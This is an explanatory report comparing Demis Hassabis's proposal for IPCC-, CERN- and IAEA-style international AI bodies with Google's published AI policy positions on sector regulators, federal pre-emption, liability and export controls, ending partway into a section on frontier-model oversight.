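# Demis Hassabis's proposal for AI versions of the IPCC, CERN and the IAEA, and Google's record on it

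## Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind and the three bodies he cites

In an interview in October 2023, Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google's artificial intelligence (AI) laboratory, Google DeepMind, proposed three kinds of international body to oversee AI. The first would be a scientific panel like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), followed by a joint research centre like the European particle physics laboratory CERN, and perhaps one day an auditing agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Milmo (2023), in *Treat risks of AI as seriously as climate crisis*, reported the interview in the Guardian as the British government prepared to host a summit on AI safety. The website OODA Loop reproduces the passage in which Hassabis names all three bodies.

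There are three questions about Hassabis's three-institution model: whether he kept proposing it after 2023, whether Google's lobbying supported it, and whether the US-led standards body he proposed in July 2026 is a step towards the three institutions or a substitute for them. Answering them requires knowing whose statements count as Google's and what the three bodies do.

### Hassabis and DeepMind

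Hassabis is a British computer scientist who started out programming AI for games and later took a doctorate in cognitive neuroscience. He founded DeepMind in 2010 with Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman, according to Gizmodo's *Google DeepMind Boss Demis Hassabis Steps Down From CEO Role*. The company became known for AlphaGo, which beat a world champion at the board game Go in 2016, and then for AlphaFold, which predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence. Hassabis shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for his work on AlphaFold.

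AlphaFold also gave him some experience of publicly funded, multinational science. In *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science*, a published conversation, Hassabis and Manyika (2026) discuss how the system learned from about 150,000 protein structures that biologists had worked out over thirty to forty years. DeepMind then predicted the structures of about 200 million proteins and released them in a free database with the European Bioinformatics Institute, part of an intergovernmental laboratory.

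Google bought DeepMind in January 2014, according to the British government's short biography, *Demis Hassabis*. TIME reports that the founders obtained a promise that their technology would never be used for military or surveillance purposes. For years the London laboratory kept considerable independence from headquarters in California, but its leaders sought more autonomy in 2021 and failed to get it. By then Google had a second large AI research group, Google Brain. According to a news report on Euronext, Sundar Pichai, chief executive of Google and its parent company Alphabet, merged the two groups in 2023 after OpenAI's ChatGPT caught the company off guard. Pichai announced on Google's blog that Hassabis would lead the development of the company's "most capable and responsible general AI systems".

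That was in April 2023. Hassabis had been running the merged unit for about six months when he gave the Guardian interview. Its work included Gemini, the family of models that Google's AI products depend on.

Hassabis has since stepped down as chief executive of Google DeepMind. On 5 August 2026 Pichai and Hassabis (2026), in *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, announced that Hassabis would become chair of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet. Koray Kavukcuoglu, until then the unit's chief technology officer, took over daily operations. Nolan (2026), in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*, notes that Kavukcuoglu reports to Pichai and does not have the title of chief executive. In a memo quoted in 9to5Google's *Demis Hassabis no longer DeepMind CEO to focus on new AGI role* (2026), Hassabis told staff that he would keep working with Pichai on "strategic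 and global AGI matters" and would advise the unit's leaders. He also remains chief executive of Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug-discovery company.

Hassabis was running Google's AI laboratory when he made his statements about global governance up to July 2026, including the standards-body proposal. Since August he has spoken as a chair with more time for such questions and no day-to-day control over what the laboratory builds.

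### AGI and frontier AI

AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, a term that people in the field use in quite different ways. Hassabis's definition is a demanding one, a system with all the cognitive capabilities of the human mind. He uses the brain as his standard because it is the only proof so far that general intelligence is possible. In the conversation with Manyika, he said that the systems of the time lacked consistency, since a model that solved olympiad problems could still make mistakes in elementary mathematics if someone rephrased the question. He said they also lacked the creativity to come up with a worthwhile new conjecture, as opposed to solving a problem posed by somebody else.

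He also suggested training a system only on what people knew in 1910 and testing whether it arrives at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. In the conversation, which came out in early 2026, he said no existing system would pass, and he left open whether larger versions of existing models would be enough or whether the field still needed a few breakthroughs. By August he was writing to staff that AGI felt "close at hand", according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026). Given his definition, that is a stronger prediction than it would be from someone who uses the term to mean software that can do most office work.

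Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, so the list of models that qualify changes quickly. For example, the industry widely saw Gemini 3, released in November 2025, as closing the gap with the leading models from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the report on Euronext. Within months, further advances by those two companies and the momentum of cheaper Chinese models had put Google on the defensive. Somebody therefore has to keep deciding which models a frontier rule covers or, if a rule takes effect at AGI, declare that a system has reached it.

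### Who speaks for Google

Pichai has the final say as chief executive. Below him, Kent Walker, president of global affairs at Google and Alphabet, oversees the company's engagement with governments around the world, according to Google's *Kent Walker*. He is also Alphabet's chief legal officer and company secretary, and by April 2026 he had handled global affairs for five years, according to Bloomberg Government's *Alphabet Legal Chief's Pay Package Dipped to $29 Million in 2025* (2026). A conference biography, GASA's *Kent Walker*, adds content policy, risk and compliance to his remit. It also says that he oversaw the creation of Google's AI Principles in 2018 and then became chair of the company's AI Responsibility Council.

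Walker usually presents Google's published positions on AI law. For instance, Dutch IT Channel's *AI-regulering VS* reports that, in his introduction to a Google white paper on governing AI in the United States, he calls overregulation or no rules at all a false choice.

James Manyika, a senior vice-president, is the third executive who speaks for the company in this area. In early 2026 his title was president for research, labs, technology and society. He talks more often about what AI does for people than about what laws should contain. Capelouto (2026) reported in *Global South more optimistic about AI than the US, Google exec says* that Manyika talked about progress in disease diagnostics and language translation for populations outside the United States and Europe at a Semafor event in September 2026.

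DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* reported in late August 2026 that an AI responsibility team of roughly 90 people would move from DeepMind to Google's global affairs organisation. The move puts the team under the executive who handles governments and brings it closer to the company's lobbying. Some employees worried that the team would lose independence and find it harder to spot risks in new models. Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety* also reports these concerns.

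This suggests a rough rule. A submission to a government, a white paper, or a policy post by Pichai or Walker gives Google's position, while an interview with Hassabis gives his own unless one of those documents repeats it. The rule is imperfect, since a minister who hears the head of Google's AI laboratory call for an international inspectorate may well assume that Google wants one, and senior executives seldom propose ideas that their employer would disown. Still, the October 2023 interview is evidence of what Hassabis thought, and only a corporate document would show that Google asked for the same thing.

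### The IPCC

Two United Nations agencies, the World Meteorological Organization (WMO) and the UN Environment Programme, set up the IPCC in 1988. Its members are governments, and any member state of the UN or the WMO may join. Its authors review published research on climate change and report what is known, how certain it is and where the evidence conflicts, but the panel does no research of its own.

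The panel works in cycles. Governments agree the outline of each report and nominate experts, and the panel's elected scientific leadership picks the authors from among them. Outside experts and governments then comment on drafts. Buck, Al Khourdajie and colleagues (2025) report in *Four scenarios for an IPCC navigating Artificial Intelligence* that the sixth cycle ran from 2015 to 2023 and involved more than 700 selected authors, many more contributors and thousands of reviewers. They produced three main reports, a final synthesis and several special reports. The full assessment is around 8,000 pages long, and the summary of the synthesis is 34. The seventh cycle began in 2023 and should end in 2029 or 2030.

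Few ministers will read 8,000 pages, so the short Summaries for Policymakers have most of the political influence. Governments have to approve these summaries, and delegates and authors go through them line by line until they reach consensus on each sentence. This is slow, and a single delegation can delay a phrase it dislikes, though the authors are there to stop any wording that contradicts the underlying chapters. But the process gives governments a common starting point. Buck and colleagues point out that negotiators under the UN climate convention do not usually dispute the official view of the science, because their own governments have already agreed to it. The panel's internal rules also require consensus, so even a policy on how authors may use AI tools would have to pass a plenary session of member governments.

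The IPCC cannot require states to act, and its mandate keeps it from telling governments which policy to choose. It is also cheap to run. Voluntary contributions of roughly ten million Swiss francs a year fund a small secretariat in Geneva, and the panel pays its authors no salary.

### CERN

Twelve European states founded CERN in 1954, largely because the large accelerators used in particle physics had grown too expensive for any one European country to build alone. These machines drive particles to nearly the speed of light and smash them together. CERN is on the French-Swiss border outside Geneva, and by 2025 it had 25 members.

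CERN's members pay in proportion to their national income and together provide well over a billion Swiss francs a year. Each has one vote on the Council, which decides what to build. These decisions commit members for a long time. The Council approved the Large Hadron Collider, a ring 27 kilometres around, in 1994, and the first beam circulated in 2008. In 2012, physicists there announced they had found the Higgs boson, a particle theorists had predicted in 1964.

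CERN builds and runs the accelerators. Large collaborations of universities and institutes, many of them from countries outside the membership, design the detectors and analyse the data, so most of the scientists who use CERN are employed by other institutions. CERN's founding convention bars it from work for military requirements and obliges it to publish its results or otherwise make them generally available. These obligations apply only to CERN, which has no authority over physics in other laboratories, and its members can leave.

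### The IAEA

The IAEA opened in Vienna in 1957, four years after President Eisenhower proposed an international atomic agency in a speech to the United Nations. It has about 180 member states. Its first job is to promote peaceful uses of nuclear technology by helping countries use it for purposes such as electricity, cancer treatment and agriculture. Its second is safeguards, the accounting, monitoring and inspection by which it checks that nobody diverts nuclear material from peaceful uses to weapons. Members pay for a regular budget of more than €400 million a year, and safeguards take the largest share.

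The agency's right to inspect comes from agreements with individual states. Most of these follow from the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, in force since 1970, which requires every member without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards on all its nuclear material. The five nuclear powers that the treaty recognises accept inspection only at the civilian sites they offer.

Safeguards resemble financial auditing. A state declares its nuclear material and the facilities that hold it, keeps accounts of what comes in and goes out, and reports the figures to the IAEA. Inspectors visit to count, weigh and sample the material, and rely on cameras and tamper-evident seals between visits. For each type of material, the agency defines a "significant quantity", roughly the amount at which it can no longer rule out that somebody could make a bomb. Inspectors aim to detect the loss of that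 much material in time for other states to react.

An audit of declared material can miss a site that a state never declared. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors learned that Iraq had been running a secret weapons programme alongside the facilities they had been checking. The IAEA responded with the Additional Protocol of 1997, which gives inspectors wider access and more information, but only in the states that agree to it.

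When inspectors find a problem that a state will not resolve, the matter goes to the agency's Board of Governors, which is made up of 35 member states. The Board can find the state in breach of its obligations and report it to the UN Security Council. The agency can impose mild penalties itself, by cutting off assistance and suspending a member's privileges. Only the Security Council can impose binding sanctions, and any of its five permanent members can veto them. The Board reported North Korea in 1993, but that year the Council only called on it to comply, and North Korea left the agency in 1994. The Board reported Iran in 2006, and the Council imposed sanctions within the year.

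| Body | What it produces | What it can compel | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPCC | Assessments of published climate research, with summaries that governments approve | Nothing | An existing scientific literature, unpaid authors, consensus among governments |
| CERN | Accelerators, experiments and published physics results | Dues from its members; nothing from outside laboratories | Long-term funding from member states, and outside institutes that build detectors and analyse data |
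| IAEA | Help with peaceful nuclear technology; findings on whether states have diverted material | Declarations and inspections, in states that have accepted safeguards | Safeguards agreements, material that inspectors can measure, the Security Council for enforcement |

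## Hassabis's case for a panel, a joint laboratory and an inspectorate

### The October 2023 interview

The Guardian published its interview with Hassabis on 24 October 2023, eight days before governments and AI companies met at Bletchley Park in England for the first AI Safety Summit. He argued that the world should take the risks of AI as seriously as climate change. He said it had taken "too long to coordinate an effective global response" to climate change, a remark that DailyAI's *DeepMind’s CEO draws comparison between AI risks and the climate crisis* (2023) also quotes. He said the world must not repeat that delay with AI.

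Hassabis argued that governments should start with the panel and build up to a CERN for AI safety, an international centre for research on making AI systems safe. He was definite about the panel and tentative about the last body, the auditing agency. He covered all three in a few sentences.

Of the three bodies Hassabis proposed, only the auditing agency, which he put last, would check up on anyone. Some outlets made the proposal sound more like regulation than it was. *Google UK’s Head of AI thinks it is an existential threat* (Das, 2023) reported a call for an independent governing body similar to the IPCC, and IBTimes UK's *Google DeepMind Chief Believes AI Risk Is Similar To Climate Crisis* described an IPCC- and CERN-like body to regulate AI.

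He told the Guardian, however, that no existing institutional model was "directly applicable" to AI, so the three bodies were examples to learn from. He also thought the danger lay in future AI models, not the ones people were already using. Google DeepMind made a similar point to the British government in its *2023 UK AI Safety Summit Response* (2023), saying that it was still building or exploring some of the safety practices the government had asked about, because they mattered most for future models.

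In May 2023 Hassabis had already signed a much starker warning, a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The other signatories included Sam Altman of OpenAI and the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). The statement didn't propose any institution to act on that priority. Hassabis was more specific in the October interview, although none of his three comparisons was new. An article on the OECD's AI policy website about a Google DeepMind paper, *DeepMind: Exploring institutions for global AI governance*, had already mentioned "repeated calls to create an IPCC, CERN or IAEA equivalent for AI", in places from US Senate hearings to the press.

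### A fuller design from Google DeepMind researchers

That paper, *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), came out in July 2023, three months before the interview, and covers the same ideas in far more detail. It describes four international bodies that governments might want for AI and the problems each would face. Three of its eleven authors worked at Google DeepMind and one at OpenAI, while most of the rest were academics, including Bengio. In a summary of the paper under the same title, Ho (2023) describes himself as a researcher on Google DeepMind's AGI Strategy and Governance Team.

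The paper's acknowledgements thank Kent Walker, Google's head of global affairs, for discussion and input, so he knew about the work. But the paper is still research. It explicitly does not argue that its four bodies are the most promising way to divide up the work, and it does not ask any government to set one up.

In *Exploring institutions for global AI governance*, which introduced the paper on the laboratory's website, Ho (2023) wrote that comparisons can be a useful start but that AI will be unlike aviation, particle physics or nuclear technology. Hassabis would later share this doubt about analogies. Because of it, the paper begins with the jobs that might need doing internationally and only then turns to what sort of organisation could do them.

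"International Institutions for Advanced AI" lists eight jobs for international bodies. Four concern science and access: conducting safety research, building agreement about opportunities and risks, developing frontier AI, and helping countries get and use it. The other four concern rules: setting safety standards, helping countries put them into practice, monitoring compliance, and controlling inputs such as computing power, data and the models themselves. In mid-2023 existing bodies were doing only a few of these jobs. The OECD and the G7 were working on consensus, for example, and international standards organisations had begun work on norms, but there was little help with implementation and little oversight or certification.

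The three bodies would be international because AI products and their effects cross borders. A country can regulate its own developers well and still be harmed by a model built or misused elsewhere. Governments also see AI as a source of national power, which gives each a reason to be lenient with its own companies.

| Body in the July 2023 paper | Main jobs | Precedents | Nearest part of Hassabis's proposal |
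|---|---|---|---|
| Commission on Frontier AI | Build expert agreement on opportunities and risks | IPCC; similar panels on biodiversity and ozone | The scientific panel |
| AI Safety Project | Conduct technical safety research | CERN; the ITER nuclear fusion project | The joint research centre |
| Frontier AI Collaborative | Acquire or develop frontier AI and share access to it | Gavi, which funds vaccines for poorer countries; the IAEA's reserve of nuclear fuel | None in October 2023, though it overlaps with his later idea of building AGI jointly |
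| Advanced AI Governance Organization | Set standards, help countries apply them, possibly monitor compliance | The UN's civil aviation agency; the Financial Action Task Force, which sets rules against money laundering; IAEA | The auditing agency, for the monitoring only |

### The panel

The Commission on Frontier AI would bring experts together to assess questions such as which dangerous capabilities future models might have, how AI could help poorer countries develop, and how regulation affects innovation. Ho and colleagues want it because experts disagree about even the largest risks, and because governments may have to act on some of them before any harm has happened. Preparing is difficult without a widely accepted account of where the technology is going.

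The main difficulty is that a panel would have little science to assess. According to the paper, 234 scientists from 66 countries wrote a recent IPCC assessment, drawing on 14,000 papers. By comparison, there was very little research on the risks of advanced AI in 2023. A panel would therefore have to do things that the IPCC can leave to others, such as organising conferences, publishing research agendas and agreeing on a common vocabulary.

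The other difficulty is political, and the lack of research makes it worse. If governments nominate the experts, as they do for the IPCC, some will nominate people who share their interests, and AI has no body of research comparable to climate science that could be used to hold those people to account. Broad membership would give the panel legitimacy but might leave its members unable to agree on anything meaningful. Ho and colleagues conclude that the aim is worthwhile in most circumstances but that a broadly representative panel might not achieve it. They suggest that smaller, less official groups of advisers may keep up better with the technology.

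Three days after the Guardian interview, Suleyman, Cuéllar and colleagues (2023) proposed a panel that avoids some of these problems. *Proposal for an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Safety (IPAIS)* also took the IPCC as its inspiration. The group had close links to Google and its rivals. It included Mustafa Suleyman, who founded DeepMind with Hassabis and later co-founded another AI company, Inflection; Eric Schmidt, Google's chief executive from 2001 to 2011; and Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic. IBTimes UK noted that Schmidt and Suleyman had called for an IPCC-like body shortly before Hassabis did.

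Their panel would cover only safety and security, leaving other questions about AI to other forums. It would regularly evaluate what AI systems can do, how fast they are improving and when they might reach particular milestones. It would help create agreed measurements where none existed. It would have no power to regulate or make policy, and at first would only establish facts.

The proposed panel would differ from the IPCC in two important ways. The IPCC reviews published research, but much of the evidence about frontier AI is held inside companies. Suleyman and colleagues therefore want the panel to protect corporate intellectual property, so that companies are comfortable sharing detailed information with it. They also want it to be free from political interference, whereas governments approve the IPCC's summaries line by line. Without that approval step, the panel should work faster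 and write more clearly, but it would have to earn governments' acceptance some other way. Suleyman and colleagues list international buy-in among the problems still to solve.

Hassabis and this group both wanted to start with a panel. He named what should come afterwards, while they said only that a successful panel could lead to more cooperation. A panel with no regulatory power is easy for AI companies to support, so the backing of several industry leaders in the same month is weak evidence that they would accept an inspectorate.

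### Two meanings of "CERN for AI"

People use "CERN for AI" to mean two very different projects, and Hassabis has used the comparison for both. In October 2023 he meant a centre for safety research, but at Davos in January 2026 he meant a joint project to build AGI. A Bloomberg interviewer had asked whether he would support a pause in developing bigger models if every other major company agreed to one. His reply, quoted in Nonzero's *Which AI Titan should you root for?*, began "I think so". He then described an international CERN in which the best scientists would "do the final steps" to AGI together, with philosophers, social scientists and economists helping to decide what the technology should be for.

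With a safety research centre, companies still build frontier models and control the weights, the learned numbers that make up a model. The centre studies how to make these models reliable and hard to misuse, so it depends on companies for access to them. Chatham House, a British think tank, also says that a CERN-like body studying the safety of frontier models would need privileged access to the companies' best systems, as well as its own data centres and laboratories.

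The AI Safety Project in the July 2023 paper is a worked-out version of this centre. It would have a lot of computing power, strong engineers and agreements with leading developers for access to their models. Governments worried about frontier risks, such as the American and British ones, would probably start it together with AI companies and civil society groups, and other countries would join over time. Ho and colleagues see two main problems:

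- The project could draw safety researchers away from the companies that build the models. Researchers may do better work when they sit close to the systems they are trying to make safe, and the companies need safety experts of their own. Giving company researchers a second post at the project would help.
- People at the project could copy a model's weights or learn how to rebuild it. Companies would be reluctant to take that chance with their most valuable asset, and a leak could also spread dangerous technology.

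They think the access problem is partly manageable, because different kinds of research need different amounts of access. Researchers can design many tests for dangerous capabilities while using a model much as an ordinary customer would. Those who study how a model works internally need the weights, but an older, less sensitive model may be enough. Even so, the authors leave open whether a separate project is the best way to make AI safer.

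A joint AGI project would train the most advanced models itself, so it would hold the weights. Company projects at the same level would have to join it, stop or compete with it. Hassabis did not say which at Davos, but he was answering a question about a pause, and he said stopping would be no use unless the whole world agreed on at least some minimum standards. Some campaigners have proposed a stricter version in which a single international facility does all high-risk development and the law bans anyone else from attempting it.

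Miles Brundage, who co-wrote the July 2023 paper, later sketched in *My recent lecture at Berkeley* how a joint project might come about. A small group of companies and countries would grow over time and eventually lead the world in AI capabilities. The members would first design chips and data centres so secure that nobody could steal a model from them. They would then work on safety and agree on a plan for going well beyond human-level AI before building such systems and distributing smaller versions around the world.

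Brundage gives two practical reasons for merging. The best security engineer and the best safety engineer each help only one company today, and it may not be the one with the most capable model. A project with a long lead could also slow down whenever safety required it, which is difficult for companies in a close race. He is not sure that the plan is right, and he thinks the main obstacle is the lack of a detailed proposal that suits the interests of companies and countries.

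The July 2023 paper comes closest to this with its Frontier AI Collaborative, although the body's primary purpose is to help countries that frontier companies serve badly. It could buy access to existing models or pay for new ones that work in neglected languages, much as Gavi negotiates bulk contracts for vaccines. More speculatively, Ho and colleagues imagine it as a neutral coalition with its own powerful AI. Countries would have less to fear from falling behind in a race, and experts could use the coalition's systems to find and fix security holes before attackers exploited them.

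The paper raises doubts about both purposes. Poor countries often lack the infrastructure, training and local businesses to make use of advanced AI, so access alone may do little for them. A system powerful enough to defend against dangerous AI would also be exceptionally dangerous in the wrong hands. The Collaborative might have to exclude states that would misuse its technology, which would make it less global.

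In one way, a joint AGI project is more like CERN than a safety research centre is, because its members would pool their money to build something expensive, while a safety centre would mostly borrow companies' machines. But it could not be as open as CERN, because it would have to protect its models from theft. Brundage suggests testing whether staff should see only parts of the research, though he also warns that too much secrecy would make other countries suspicious.

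The two projects also belong at different points in Hassabis's sequence. A safety research centre can open long before anyone agrees to inspections. A joint AGI project meant to replace the race between companies needs something like inspectors first, so that governments know nobody is running a secret rival. When Hassabis brings up CERN in later interviews, he may therefore be asking for either a modest research programme or a change in who builds AGI.

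### The inspectorate

Hassabis spoke only of auditing, but in the July 2023 paper monitoring is one of several jobs for the Advanced AI Governance Organization, and the authors are less sure about it than about the others. The organisation would first set safety standards and help countries apply them. This would save each national regulator from working out the rules alone and make it easier for companies to operate across borders. The organisation would add monitoring where states had reasons to undercut one another.

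The more intrusive monitoring is, the harder it is to get countries to agree to it. The least intrusive kind is self-reporting, as when governments report their own progress under the Paris climate agreement. The UN's civil aviation agency and the Financial Action Task Force go further and check whether countries have adopted good rules, and sometimes whether they enforce them. Finding and inspecting large data centres, which Ho and colleagues compare in part to IAEA safeguards, would be more intrusive still.

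They describe three difficulties. Setting international standards is slow, while AI changes quickly. It is also hard to decide which systems the rules should cover, because billions of people already use AI and a model that was at the frontier a year ago may now be outdated and widely available. Finally, countries may refuse to take part because they suspect others of cheating in secret or worry that inspectors will pass their secrets to an adversary. The authors note that negotiations over verification often fail, as they did for the Biological Weapons Convention.

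Big AI projects are hard to hide, which makes inspection somewhat more realistic. Advanced AI needs a great deal of computing power, and a small number of countries make the chips and run the large cloud services. Automated monitoring might also let inspectors check a large training run without seeing everything in it. To get countries to join, members could refuse to import AI from places the organisation had not certified, just as states can close their airspace to flights from countries that fail aviation standards. They could also offer incentives such as computing power or access to the Collaborative's models.

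The IAEA makes this kind of offer by pairing inspection with help on peaceful nuclear technology. *Can a dual mandate be a model for the global governance of AI?* (Law and Ho, 2023) discusses what AI policy can learn from this dual mandate to promote and control a technology. A dual mandate for AI would mean combining the Collaborative with the Governance Organization, so that countries that accept inspection also get access to useful systems.

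Such help may also spread the danger. Law and Ho cite research on the links between peaceful nuclear cooperation and the spread of nuclear weapons. The problem is harder with general-purpose AI, because a model that helps a country develop medicines may also help someone there develop a toxin. In October 2023, Hassabis borrowed only the IAEA's auditing role, which avoids this problem but leaves unclear why a country without a leading AI company would want to join.

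### The case for the order

The best argument for Hassabis's order is that each body would make the next one easier to set up. Governments that disagree about whether AI is dangerous have little reason to let inspectors into their data centres. In a paper on international assessments of AI, the Carnegie Endowment (2024) argued that experience with climate change suggests a shared, science-based understanding is an important first step towards acting together. Ho and colleagues similarly argue that countries are unlikely to adopt standards without some agreement on the risks. Governments that do not trust each other can still join a panel, because it does not compel them to do anything.

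Even when governments agree that a risk is real, inspectors need to know what to look for. The IAEA has defined "significant quantities" of nuclear material, but for AI somebody first has to develop tests for dangerous capabilities and decide what result should stop a company from releasing a model. A shared research centre could do this, and governments would have more reason to trust tests that their own scientists had helped design than tests from a single company or a rival country.

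Starting with the panel and the joint laboratory also limits what is lost if cooperation stalls, because both are useful even if no inspectorate follows. An inspectorate would have nothing to enforce without agreed standards.

The proposal's weak point is time. The IPCC had existed for 35 years when Hassabis used climate change as his example of a response that came too late, so good evidence does not guarantee action. It took 17 years to get from Eisenhower's speech to the treaty that obliges most countries to accept nuclear safeguards. Hassabis told Perrigo (2025), in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military*, that AGI was perhaps five to ten years away, and by August 2026 he was calling it "close at hand". If he is right, governments do not have time to build the bodies one after another.

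The steps could overlap instead. Ho and colleagues suggest that smaller groups of leading AI countries may need to deal with urgent risks first, while broader membership matters more for long-term agreement. A few such countries could try out inspection methods on one another's data centres while a panel was still writing its first report. This would keep most of the sequence's benefits, because other countries would still see the evidence before anyone asked them to accept inspectors. But it depends on the United States and China being willing to start early, even though each has a lot to hide from the other.

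## Google's case for existing regulators and one national set of rules

Google's published policy is mostly about national law. Since 2023 the company has asked governments to leave most uses of AI to the agencies that already regulate medicine, finance and other industries. In 2025 it asked the US government to replace differing state laws on frontier AI with one national framework. It wants other countries to adopt common technical standards and accept tests that a developer's own government has run.

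Google sets out this position in four main documents. The earliest is *A Policy Agenda for Responsible Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, a white paper for governments in general. *A policy agenda for responsible AI progress* (Walker, 2023) introduced it on 19 May 2023. On 12 June 2023, Google sent comments to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a US Commerce Department agency that was asking how to hold AI developers to account. Google's *Response to the National Science Foundation’s and Office of Science & Technology* (2025) gave the Trump administration the company's ideas for a national AI Action Plan. The newest document is Google's white paper *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026).

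The NTIA comments deal mainly with how a country should organise its regulators. The other three cover more ground:

| Issue | May 2023 white paper | March 2025 response | June 2026 white paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| New agency | Mostly existing regulators, though some problems "may require new organizations and institutions" | Existing sector rules, with direct intervention only where clearly necessary | An industry-funded body under federal supervision, for frontier models only |
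| Testing before release | Expert risk assessments for high-risk uses | Voluntary government tests for national-security risks | Developers confirm that they followed their own safety framework; early government access to some models |
| US state laws | Not specific to the United States | Federal law should override state laws on frontier models | The federal government should lead on national security |
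| Liability | Governments should clarify who is liable for misuse | Whoever controls a step answers for it; developers do not answer for customers' misuse | Existing law, with updates where needed |
| Export controls | New controls on specific risky software and on certain organisations | Support in principle, with lighter burdens on US cloud companies | No section on them |
| Other countries | Common rules based on the OECD's work; a forum of companies and governments | International standards, and tests by a developer's home government that others accept | Other countries accept US approvals |

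### Why Google prefers sector regulators

Google made its clearest argument about agencies in its NTIA comments. In a passage reproduced in Newsio's *Google challenges OpenAI’s calls for government A.I. czar* (2023), the company supported a "hub-and-spoke approach" over a "Department of AI". The hub would be a central agency such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes technical standards and guidance but is not a regulator. The spokes would be the regulators for individual industries.

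For example, NIST might work out how to measure a model's error rate. A financial regulator would then decide how many errors to accept in a system that approves loans, and a health regulator would do the same for a system that reads scans. Each would enforce its decision with its existing powers.

Relying on existing regulators suits a technology whose risks depend heavily on how people use it. In its 2025 response, Google contrasted autocorrect with a healthcare application in an emergency room. A health regulator already knows what a dangerous mistake looks like in a hospital. A new AI department would have to learn this for every industry, or write rules so general that they fitted none well. It would also need a law, a budget and staff before it could start work.

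Some critics of the industry reasoned similarly. Emily Bender, a computational linguist at the University of Washington, wanted companies to get some kind of certification before deploying AI systems. But she thought the process should depend on what each system was for, and that existing agencies should keep their jurisdiction, as Newsio reports.

Google had already applied this principle to safety checks in May 2023. The white paper defined a system as high-risk if its intended use could seriously harm people or property or cut off access to essential services. These systems would need documentation of their purpose and known risks, and a risk assessment by independent experts from inside or outside the company. Regulators could penalise violations only after giving companies a reasonable chance to fix them. According to Search Engine Journal, Google agreed in the NTIA comments that audits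 and certification could help show that a system was trustworthy, but warned that they would be hard to carry out because so many things affect a system's risk.

The hub-and-spoke model only works if sector regulators understand AI, and in 2023 many did not. Google proposed that agencies report regularly on where they lacked capacity. The NTIA accepted much of the case for sector-specific rules in its March 2024 report, but it concluded that not every regulator had enough expertise and that some risks cut across industries. It expected agencies to need more capacity and possibly new powers. The Washington Examiner's *A 'Department of AI'?* points out that NIST, the hub, cannot enforce anything unless Congress gives it more authority.

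The arrangement works least well for dangers that aren't specific to one industry. A model that can help someone make a biological weapon is dangerous even if no bank or hospital buys it. Partly because of such dangers, OpenAI and Microsoft wanted a new national agency to license developers. In mid-2023, OpenAI's founders also publicly proposed an international authority, like the IAEA, that could inspect systems above a certain capability, require audits and restrict how companies deployed them. Walker told the Washington Post that he was "not opposed" to a new regulator to license large language models, but he thought NIST was well placed to take the lead.

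The NTIA report cites the comments, which favor sector regulators, as coming from Google DeepMind, the laboratory Hassabis ran. That does not show that he was involved in them. The comments are also compatible with what he proposed four months later, since a country can use hub-and-spoke regulation at home and still join a scientific panel or accept foreign inspectors.

### Why Google wants one national framework

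By March 2025 Google was putting much more weight on competition. It told the Trump administration that AI policymaking had for too long "paid disproportionate attention to the risks" and often ignored the harm bad regulation could do. It asked the administration to support pre-emption, in which federal law would override state laws that affect frontier models. In a public summary, Google called the state rules a "chaotic patchwork".

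The argument is strongest for rules about how companies build models. A developer usually trains one model and offers it across the country, so it cannot easily follow one set of training rules for California and another for Texas. The strictest state may end up setting the rules for everyone, although people in other states cannot vote there. Google also argued that frontier AI is a federal matter because it affects national security. The federal government has the intelligence agencies and weapons laboratories, and no state can match their knowledge of what would help an attacker.

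The case for a single national framework does not settle how strict it should be, and what Americans would get in exchange for giving up state laws depends on that. Most of the frontier safety measures Google suggested in 2025 were voluntary. The Commerce Department and NIST would create voluntary tests for major risks, write security guidelines and develop safety benchmarks. If Congress had replaced binding state laws with only these measures, developers would have had fewer legal duties.

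Google softened its wording in 2026. In its June white paper, the company said it had supported initiatives in various states, including legislation requiring developers to publish safety frameworks, but that the federal government should "ultimately be the lead jurisdiction" on national security.

Google's approach to liability follows from the idea that rules should depend on how AI is used. In 2025 it proposed that whoever has the most control over a step in building or using an AI system should be responsible for that step. For example, if a lender buys a general-purpose model and uses it to screen applicants, the developer may never see the applications or learn how the lender acts on the results, so the lender is better placed to prevent unfair decisions. The developer would have to give the lender information about how the model works, but would not be responsible for misuse by customers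 or end users.

This is reasonable for the lender, but less so when a frontier model helps a stranger attack a power grid, because the developer decided how capable to make the model, what safeguards to give it and whether to release it. A test based on control could therefore return much of the responsibility to the developer, but Google's blanket exclusion for misuse would remove it.

Google's commercial interests are easiest to see in the passage on export controls. The company supported the controls' national-security goals but objected to the AI Diffusion rule, which the outgoing Biden administration had issued in January 2025 to limit exports of advanced chips and models. Google said rules like this put "disproportionate burdens on U.S. cloud service providers", of which it is one. It also asked for more money for the office that enforces export controls and more cooperation with other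 countries on enforcement. Meyer (2025), in *American AI companies have very different ideas about regulation*, reported that the big American developers disagreed about what should go into the Action Plan, so Google's response should not be treated as the industry's view.

### The exception for frontier models

In June 2026 Google proposed an institution for the most capable models. Walker (2026), in *Read our white paper on a pragmatic approach to AI governance*, described it as a "nimble way to keep people safe without impacting progress". The paper cites recent advances in models' cybersecurity and biology capabilities as a reason for new safeguards. Dangers in these two areas had been hard to assign to anyone under the hub-and-spoke approach.

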